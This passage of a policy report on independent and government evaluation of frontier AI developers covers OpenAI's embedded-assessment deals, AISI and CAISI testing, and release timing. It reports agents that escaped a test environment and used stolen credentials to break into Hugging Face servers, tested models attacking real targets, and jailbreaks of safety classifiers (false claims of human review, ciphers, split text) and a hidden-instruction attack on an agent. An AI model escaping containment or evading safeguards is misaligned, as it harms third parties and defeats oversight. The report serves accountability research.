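3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
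4. The company does not retaliate over reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators have some protection against lawsuits, and funding that they can expect to continue after a bad report.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. Exceptions protect data belonging to customers and other third parties.

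Some signatories, including Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, run evaluation organisations that would benefit from these terms. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, are academics. The letter doesn't specify how long a redaction may last or who settles disputes over redactions.

### How the companies came to promise embedded access

The letter responded to promises the heads of the largest developers had just made. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of the model host Hugging Face to get information they needed for a task. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate, published a detailed report in late August.

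According to Apollo Research, leaders of frontier AI companies called in September for pacing the development of the most capable models, starting with embedded evaluators. The order makes sense because companies that agree to slow down need someone to check that the others are too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay on the subject, and the company pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman responded on 12 September by promising "employee-like access" at OpenAI. By the time of the open letter, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also called for embedded evaluators.

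"Employee-like access" can mean very different levels of access, since a new salesperson and the head of a training team are both employees. The open letter therefore specifies highly privileged employees, particularly senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments. The pledges also left the length of the work and the publication rules to later contracts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a 21 September paper from the research group GovAI, recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least once a quarter. It also recommended that evaluators cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, those agents' security controls and permissions, and the alignment of the models.

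### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Depending on the assessment, they would get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

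| Assessor | Subject | Main published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, using models' internal workings | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run, access and resources |
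| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site from early December, one public report |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training software rewards success. OpenAI has agreed in principle to a second METR assessment, which would test the company's monitoring of AI agents.

Transluce comes close to full independence and editorial control. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace, and it controls the content of its report subject to two restrictions on publication. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is unavoidable when outsiders work with unreleased models, but OpenAI could use confidentiality as a pretext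 to keep out a known critic. Requiring OpenAI to give written reasons for each rejection would help.

Goodfire is a weaker case as an independent reviewer. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its freedom, but a recent takeover target has an unusual relationship with its potential buyer. The larger problem is that Goodfire's task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. This work is useful, but it makes Goodfire mainly an outside adviser, and OpenAI should not count it as a fourth independent check. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally prevent people from moving straight from a reviewer to the company it has reviewed.

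**Several points of view.** OpenAI partly meets this condition, because it chose four capable organisations with different methods. But all four are working on alignment and safeguards, and the first phase includes no specialist in, for example, biological weapons or the effects of chatbots on children. OpenAI has also given each assessor a separate subject, which avoids duplication but means that two teams will seldom answer the same question independently. Transluce's published terms don't mention a right to compare findings with the other three assessors.

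OpenAI's agreements are good on disclosure of their own terms. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can also publicly explain the limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" and regards as essential. In the example with invented numbers above, such rights would let readers tell a clean report from a censored one.

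The redaction rules are much looser than those in the letter. OpenAI sees Transluce's report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover most of the evidence because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Under Apollo Research's agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. This safeguard is useful, but in practice the two motives can be hard to separate. For example, a log that shows a monitor failing is both confidential and unfavourable, so OpenAI can truthfully cite confidentiality when asking for its removal.

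The strictest rule bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, at least one of which Transluce will have access to. A company has a commercial reason for such a rule, since competitors would like to know what it is about to release. But some of the gravest risks arise during internal use, and if Transluce finds a serious fault in one of these models, the public may not learn of it. The rule could instead have let Transluce publish a conclusion about the risk without describing the model's abilities or design.

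The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work, will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and the committee, directly if necessary. This access comes close to the letter's demand for unfiltered contact with the board, and many earlier evaluators had nothing comparable, but its value depends on what the committee does with the report.

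Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI confirms it in an official statement. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off during part of a training run, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records. If it doesn't have access to those records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

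The attestation rule has some merit because employees can be wrong, and a formal statement commits the company to an answer it may later have to defend. But the rule works worst for facts that exist only in people's memories, such as whether a manager pressed a team to finish its tests early. Asking for an attestation may also reveal which employee has been talking, especially if only three people attended the meeting. A better rule would let the evaluator publish an account from several employees, label it unconfirmed, and print the company's reply beside it.

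The published terms offer little protection against retaliation. Transluce has a route for complaints about access and redactions, but its list of terms includes no promise by OpenAI not to sue over good-faith work. After the pilot, Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with deeper access, but they have not settled the details. OpenAI could therefore punish an unwelcome report without breaking any agreement, by offering Transluce less next time. A contract that guaranteed the second assessment whatever the first one found would remove much of the pressure on Transluce.

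The agreements clearly fail the condition that reviewers have access like that of senior employees. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It will see a handful of models, their raw reasoning, a selection of OpenAI's internal tests and a large number of records from past runs, and OpenAI decides whether it gets anything more. Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR. That would probably make an employee hesitate to raise a worry about their own department. At six weeks or even four months, the pilots are also much shorter than the continuous assessment that GovAI recommended.

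### Is it an advance?

Critics judge the agreements against Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. None could read Slack, the messaging system in which staff discuss their work. She argued that employees help outsiders by telling them what they have missed. This is a serious objection, because an evaluator with a fixed list of documents can answer only the questions that the list's writer thought of. Tomek Korbak, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, similarly wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors have real employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

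OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The claim that there are no standards is only partly true, because the open letter had set out five conditions two months earlier, though no one had tried them all in practice.

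The strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour is the comparison with earlier reviews. METR had API access to GPT-5.6 Sol, with the safeguards on and off, and could read its reasoning, but it could not tell from that evaluation whether later models were simply becoming better at evading OpenAI's monitors. METR said that finding out would require deep access to internal systems. Under the new arrangement, it can examine checkpoints, training records and alerts from a very large training run and choose what to look for. No law required OpenAI to allow this. Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI has retreated from Altman's pledge, still welcomes the programme and calls the assessors credible.

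Both sides have a good case, because the programme is a real improvement on earlier reviews but much less than Altman promised. Its value now depends largely on how OpenAI interprets the agreements, and the first dispute has already started. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was limiting the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence the decision while talks were continuing.

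Their statements conflict less than they seem to. For the first of two stages, OpenAI had promised Apollo "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data, which could mean one part of one model's training. But Apollo had set out to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that tough testing did not bring out such behaviour, that it had not occurred during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. A small part of the training data might provide some evidence about the first claim but very little about the third. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said earlier that the pilot's terms fell short of its own standards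 for a credible embedded evaluation. It went ahead anyway, presumably hoping for better terms later.

Apollo could complain publicly because its agreement lets it describe the limits of its work. Under an ordinary NDA, the public might have heard nothing until the report appeared, if at all. A contract that named the training runs and listed the evidence needed to test each claim would have left much less to argue about.

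### A published finding from Anthropic

METR has also assessed Anthropic, the company whose pledge began the series. On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development. NPR says METR found a significant acceleration, and that this led some people to call for new regulation. METR was evidently able to publish the finding, although it caused public alarm.

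This is a fairly weak test of editorial freedom, however, because the finding could also impress investors and customers. A report that Anthropic's monitoring had failed, or that its managers had ignored a warning, would be a harder test. The same questions apply to any METR report on Anthropic as to the OpenAI pilots: which conclusions the company could have blocked, which staff METR could speak to in private, and whether METR could say what it had been unable to see.

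### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

An evaluator's contract does not necessarily protect the employees who talk to the evaluator. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The three were Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

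According to ABC News, OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three people dismissed "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company described a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what they had shared.

The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He said the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no further details. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing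 material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers sent and what OpenAI's policies allowed. A company may dismiss someone who gives away real secrets, even to a trustworthy recipient. But a technical contact for an outside investigation has to share confidential information every day, so a company that wanted to dismiss an awkward employee could easily find something that person should not have sent. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals may make other employees afraid to speak, as the three researchers fear, because those employees don't know what the policies allowed either.

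The November agreements may help employees on Apollo's approved list and hurt those who aren't on it. Listed employees can point to permission to speak, which makes it harder for OpenAI to call an ordinary conversation a breach, but everyone else is more exposed than before. A clear written rule on what employees may share, and a promise not to fire anyone for an honest mistake in following it, would protect both groups.

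### What safe harbours and whistleblower rules would cover

A legal safe harbour is a promise that someone who follows certain rules will not face a lawsuit or another penalty. In AI it mainly concerns researchers who test a public model without a contract. To find out whether a chatbot will help a stalker, a researcher may have to break the company's terms of use. The company could then close the researcher's account or sue, perhaps under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Under a safe harbour, the company would promise to do neither if the researcher acted in good faith, avoided other people's data, and reported dangerous flaws privately before publishing them.

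Software security offers a partial precedent. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. Much AI testing also isn't security research in the usual sense, because work such as checking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm doesn't involve breaking into a system.

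Contracted evaluators need less protection of this kind, because their agreement already permits the tests. That permission should still be explicit and cover the evaluator's staff as well as the organisation. A developer can promise not to sue over its own losses, but it cannot waive anyone else's claims. If an agent breaks into an unrelated company during a test, as happened several times in the summer of 2026, that company can still sue the evaluator. The contract should therefore specify which side pays for such harm. Otherwise, a small evaluator might have to avoid the most realistic tests.

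Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing or danger from inside an organisation. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for safety risks who report certain dangers. It also bars contracts that would prevent such reports. Employees need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe, or that the company has violated the law. They must report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate the problem.

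SB 53 protects an employee who tells the attorney general about a catastrophic risk, but not one who gives the same information to an outside evaluator such as METR. The law probably does not protect embedded evaluators either, because they work for a different organisation. It is also doubtful that it would have helped the three researchers in their dispute with OpenAI, which concerned communication with outsiders. Legislators could close part of the gap by adding accredited evaluators to the law's list of recipients and giving evaluators' own staff the same protection.

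The European Union's whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors and the people who work for those contractors. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. In some cases, such as an imminent danger to the public, it also protects a person who goes straight to the press. But the directive covers only reports about breaches of the law, and a model can be dangerous in a way that no law yet forbids, so a contract has to give evaluators a right to raise such dangers.

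A contract can also silence people after the work has ended. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press exposed it. An evaluator should refuse any similar non-disparagement clause, because it can forbid true criticism that reveals no secrets.

### Clauses to look for

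The table summarizes clauses that an evaluator could propose, next to wording that should worry a reader. The time periods are suggestions. An evaluator that can't get all of these clauses should insist on the right to publish the terms and to announce what the developer refused or removed. These disclosures reveal no trade secrets and let readers judge how much the missing clauses matter.

| Subject | What the contract should provide | Wording to worry about |
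|---|---|---|
| Scope | A list of the claims to assess and, for each one, the models, training runs and records that the evaluator will receive | "Selected" models or "relevant" data, chosen later by the developer |
| Further access | A written answer to each request within five working days, with reasons for any refusal | Access "at the developer's discretion", with no deadline |
| Conclusions | The evaluator alone decides what to conclude and when to publish | The developer must "review and approve" the report |
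| Redactions | The developer has 14 days to request them for listed reasons such as security or trade secrets. The evaluator marks each one, and it lapses after a year unless the developer justifies an extension | The developer may remove any "non-public information" |
| Unreleased models | The evaluator may publish its judgment of the risk within 90 days, without technical details | A ban on all results, with no end date |
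| Staff | Any employee may discuss matters within the scope in private, and the developer will not try to identify who said what | Approved employees only, with a manager present |
| Urgent danger | The evaluator may take a credible and serious danger to the developer's board and a named government institute at any time | All communication must go through one contact at the company |
| Retaliation | No lawsuit, loss of agreed access or withheld payment over good-faith work or its findings | Either side may end the agreement at any time without giving a reason |
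| Disclosure of terms | The evaluator may publish the terms, the access it received and everything the developer refused or removed | The existence or terms of the agreement are confidential |

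## Government institutes as reviewers

A government institute loses no income if it offends a developer, and its staff may know secrets that no private evaluator could learn. But it needs the developer's permission to test a model, and it takes instructions from politicians who have their own plans for AI. In 2026 the British and American institutes both ran into serious difficulties, most of which came from the US government rather than from a developer.

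### Two institutes without legal powers

AISI, the British institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023, the year Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. By 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, but in 2026 AISI still had no right under any act of Parliament to examine a model, so developers could refuse it access.

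CAISI, its American counterpart, is much smaller. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards and does not regulate companies. Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute in the 2024 financial year, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still describes it as "tiny". CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden. President Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office. The institute survived, but its purpose and powers depend largely on what each administration wants from it.

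Both institutes compete with developers for staff. AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is generous for the civil service but far below what a frontier developer can pay. Many of the institutes' experts have worked at the companies whose models they test. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the American institute under Biden, had also worked at OpenAI. Such moves carry the same risks as at private evaluators. Requiring officials to wait before joining a company they had tested would make recruitment even harder.

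### The American agreements

In August 2024 the American institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after public release, and to do joint research with it on testing and reducing risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

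CAISI filled part of that gap on 5 May 2026 by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reports that it had already renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models.

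NIST announced the agreements without publishing their full texts. The announcements do not specify a minimum testing period, who may publish the results, or how either side can withdraw.

In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The Claude report included the unwelcome finding that publicly known jailbreaks, or tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, defeated the model's built-in protections in most of the American tests. Anthropic did not block publication of that result, though it may not have had the right to.

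No law required the companies to sign their agreements with CAISI, and nothing public suggests that CAISI could enforce them if a company stopped cooperating. A reluctant company could also stay in its agreement, hand over a model only a few days before launch, and still claim that the government had tested it.

### What governments bring

To judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which information is hard to obtain, and governments keep some of it secret. Private evaluators and the developer's own staff can recognise a textbook answer about nuclear physics, but without security clearance they cannot tell whether a more unusual answer matches a real weapon design. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the institutes with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling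 (working out who might attack a system and how). CAISI can also call on TRAINS, a task force of national-security specialists from several agencies.

The institutes' other advantage is public funding, which lets them test several competing developers without needing business from any of them. AISI's case is slightly different because Anthropic and Amazon's cloud-computing arm are among the backers of its Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025 to pay for outside safety research. The fund does not pay for AISI's tests, but AISI should still disclose the connection when it reports on Anthropic.

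Despite its public funding, an institute that displeases a developer may get the next model late or not at all, just like an unpaid private evaluator.

### The safeguard tests of 2025

The best evidence for the value of government testing comes from work on Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, which both companies described in September 2025.

Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI several early versions of its safety filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The institutes tested them on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then try it against progressively stronger safeguards. They also saw the classifiers' score for each message, so they could tell at once whether a change to an attack had helped. Anthropic supplied descriptions of the safeguards, lists of known weaknesses and its detailed rules on forbidden content.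 The teams were in touch daily during critical phases.

The testers found that the classifiers could miss dangerous material if the text falsely claimed that a human had already reviewed it. Anthropic patched this weakness. Other attacks used ciphers or split harmful text into innocent-looking fragments, and Anthropic improved its filters in response. More seriously, the testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. It disguised harmful conversations from the classifiers. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness, because patching this one attack would have left similar ones open. The institutes also built software that refined attacks automatically and turned a fairly weak jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its defences when it published its account.

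CAISI examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser and other software for its user. CAISI found two security flaws that an attacker could combine with hidden instructions to the model. Under some conditions, the attacker could then control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI focused on biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Some of these reports led to changes in the product and in how OpenAI enforced its rules.

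These accounts come from the companies themselves and don't show whether the institutes asked for anything that the companies refused. But the flaws they describe are specific, and a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own products. Both sides also wanted much the same thing, since a developer benefits from closing a hole in its filters and can usually do so without delaying a launch for long. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release would have been a much harder test of whether they could work together.

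### What AISI could and could not check in GPT-5.5

The limits of this cooperation became clear in April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. AISI had tested the model's hacking ability and found it the most capable in the world on individual cybersecurity tasks. The model could also complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

OpenAI released a version to the general public anyway, relying on safeguards to restrict its most dangerous abilities to users OpenAI had vetted. The model was supposed to refuse worrying requests from everyone else. But AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version to verify this.

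AISI had therefore established that the model was dangerous without safeguards and that an earlier version of the safeguards had failed, but not whether the repaired safeguards worked. OpenAI's case for a public release depended on the repaired safeguards. Transformer mentions no check of the final safeguards by CAISI either.

OpenAI said that outside testers working for it had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. This is useful evidence, but blocking known attacks is easier than withstanding new ones. AISI had broken the earlier version by inventing an attack, so the natural test was to let the same experts try to invent another.

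Shakeel Hashim concluded in Transformer that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe to release. He acknowledged that the repairs might well have worked and that OpenAI also monitored requests and banned suspicious accounts. His criticism is fair. The first jailbreak took six hours, so a second attempt would probably have taken a few days at most, including setup. If a developer changes the safeguards again after the last test, it should disclose this in the system card, next to the institute's result.

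### Changes of political direction

In June 2025 the Trump administration gave the American institute its present name, removing "safety" and adding "innovation". The institute continued to test models, though many people had expected it to move from AI safety to speeding up AI development, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The British government had made a milder change to AISI that February, replacing "Safety" with "Security" in its name and announcing that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

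Leadership changes have probably harmed CAISI more than its new name has. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the job of director after four days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes this to his ties to Anthropic. An institute can reasonably keep a new director away from decisions about a former employer, especially if the director still has a financial interest in it. But the government was in an open dispute with Anthropic at the time, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials were worried about a conflict of interest or hostile to the company.

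Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. MeriTalk reports that he resigned after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. The Commerce Department said it might name a permanent director within weeks. In November, ABC News reported that CAISI still had no permanent director and that its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about its independence.

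By then CAISI had also stopped publishing its research. In June, administration officials told it to pause its public reports on AI models but to keep testing and share its findings inside the government, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. They gave the order amid growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

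Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to two White House officials and asked them to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Budd 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's earlier reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

The officials had a reasonable argument for secrecy, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. But CAISI could publish its conclusion without the method, as the two institutes did in 2024. When OpenAI gained the right to block some of METR's conclusions, METR could at least warn its readers, whereas a government unit has less freedom to criticise the people who silence it.

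### How Britain lost access to American models

AISI tests mainly American models, so it depends on the US government, which it does not answer to. In September 2026, reports emerged that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

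The Telegraph reported in October that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, but had now dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) repeated the report and said the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment. The administration's request probably explains much of what happened in September. AISI's mishap in July, when models under test attacked real targets, may also have made developers more cautious.

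Whatever the causes, AISI had no legal power to insist. This should worry other countries that plan to rely on their own institutes, because very few of them have a frontier developer. A written agreement with the American government might protect foreign institutes better than separate agreements with each company, although a later administration could withdraw from that too.

The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. It has much less experience than AISI in testing frontier models, so it still needs outside experts to make good use of that access.

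### The state as customer and competitor

Governments also buy AI, and a customer's wishes can conflict with a reviewer's. The American armed forces wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and in February 2026 the Pentagon effectively blacklisted the company. Meanwhile, another part of the government was helping Anthropic strengthen a different set of safeguards, which served other purposes. Even so, a developer may wonder how freely it should disclose its weaknesses to a government that is also pressing it to loosen safeguards.

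In June the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models, citing national security. Such orders may be justified, but voluntary testing depends on companies' willingness to share, and a company that expects a worrying test result to lead to an order has a reason to show CAISI less.

Intelligence agencies have a more awkward conflict of interest. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects American government systems and also breaks into foreign ones. It was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, although the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. Such an agency may prefer to keep a dangerous ability or a software flaw to itself. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for spying for years and warned Microsoft only in 2017, after someone had stolen the tool that exploited it.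 That May, criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England.

Governments also want their own companies to outcompete foreign ones. NIST describes CAISI as the industry's main point of contact within the US government and says its agreements aim partly for a clear understanding of international AI competition. CAISI's critical reports on DeepSeek may be accurate, but an institute with this role has more reason to publicise faults in Chinese models than in American ones, so it is worth checking whether it ran the same tests on both.

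The British government has similarly mixed interests. On the day it renamed AISI in February 2025, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services, and it signed one with OpenAI that July. Ministers who hope for investment and better services from a developer may not welcome an alarming report about its models. There is no public evidence that these interests have influenced AISI's findings, and AISI's results on GPT-5.5 were unflattering to OpenAI.

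### American testing in December 2026

The United States now has two voluntary schemes for testing models before release. One consists of CAISI's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The other comes from *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June.

The order told security officials to design a secret test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval.

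Thirty days is about 21 working days, only slightly more than the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for the lowest of their three access levels. It is also the maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still take part. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day period. The scheme also selects models only by their hacking ability. A model that was unusually good at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would not qualify, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

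The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme will leave gaps if important developers stay out or officials define the covered models too narrowly. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in government systems creates an attractive target for attackers. Critics quoted in Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) doubt that the tests will change much about how and when companies release models. According to the article's headline, cuts under the administration's cost-cutting drive weakened US security teams.

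The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies another weakness: the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The author, Mingyan Liu, suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could probably catch technical errors, but would be less well placed to object if the department wanted to keep a dangerous ability secret.

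The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary AI testing framework. It did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). CBS News reported in September that the framework was still secret, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the records. Despite the agreement, the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

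The six companies promised to hire auditors under a separate accord, which a White House task force oversees. Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The US government can test many of the most capable models before release, but the public cannot find out how long a test lasted, what standard the testers applied or whether the model passed. If a system card mentions only that CAISI tested a model, readers learn very little about its safety. A developer that wants credit for the test should ask CAISI for permission to publish the main findings, the test dates and the version tested. If the government refuses, the developer can at least disclose the refusal.

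## Who can delay a release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 14 days, but an outside review of it will take 30. If nobody makes a decision, a default rule determines what happens on day 14, even if the reviewers have good access, a fair fee and the right to publish. The release might go ahead unless someone objects, wait for the report, or go ahead on the understanding that someone can recall the model later.

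### Fourteen days and thirty

An example with invented numbers shows how much the rule matters. Out of 100 models, 20 have a serious fault. A full 30-day review finds 16 of these faults, each with an equal chance of turning up on any day, and raises no false alarms. By day 14, the reviewer can expect to have found seven or eight.

| Default rule | Sound models launch on | Faulty models launched | Faulty models still available after day 30 |
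|---|---|---|---|
| Launch unless the reviewer objects | Day 14 | 12 or 13 | 12 or 13 |
| Launch waits for the report | Day 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Launch, with recall afterwards | Day 14 | 20 | 4 |
| Objection before launch and recall afterwards | Day 14 | 12 or 13 | 4 |

Waiting for the report delays 80 sound models by 16 days each, or 1,280 days in total. Compared with the combined rule in the last row, it stops eight or nine faulty models from launching. Each would have been available for about eight days before being recalled, so waiting avoids 68 days of access to faulty models. The four faulty models that the review misses also launch 16 days later, which avoids another 64 days of access. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if a day of access to a faulty model does more than about ten times as much harm as a day's delay to a sound one. A model that sometimes gives bad tax advice probably doesn't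 reach that ratio, but one that could help someone make a dangerous virus might easily do so.

The example overstates the value of recall by assuming that it works. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one whose weights it has published, because copies stay on other people's machines. Recalling a model also can't undo what users have already done with it.

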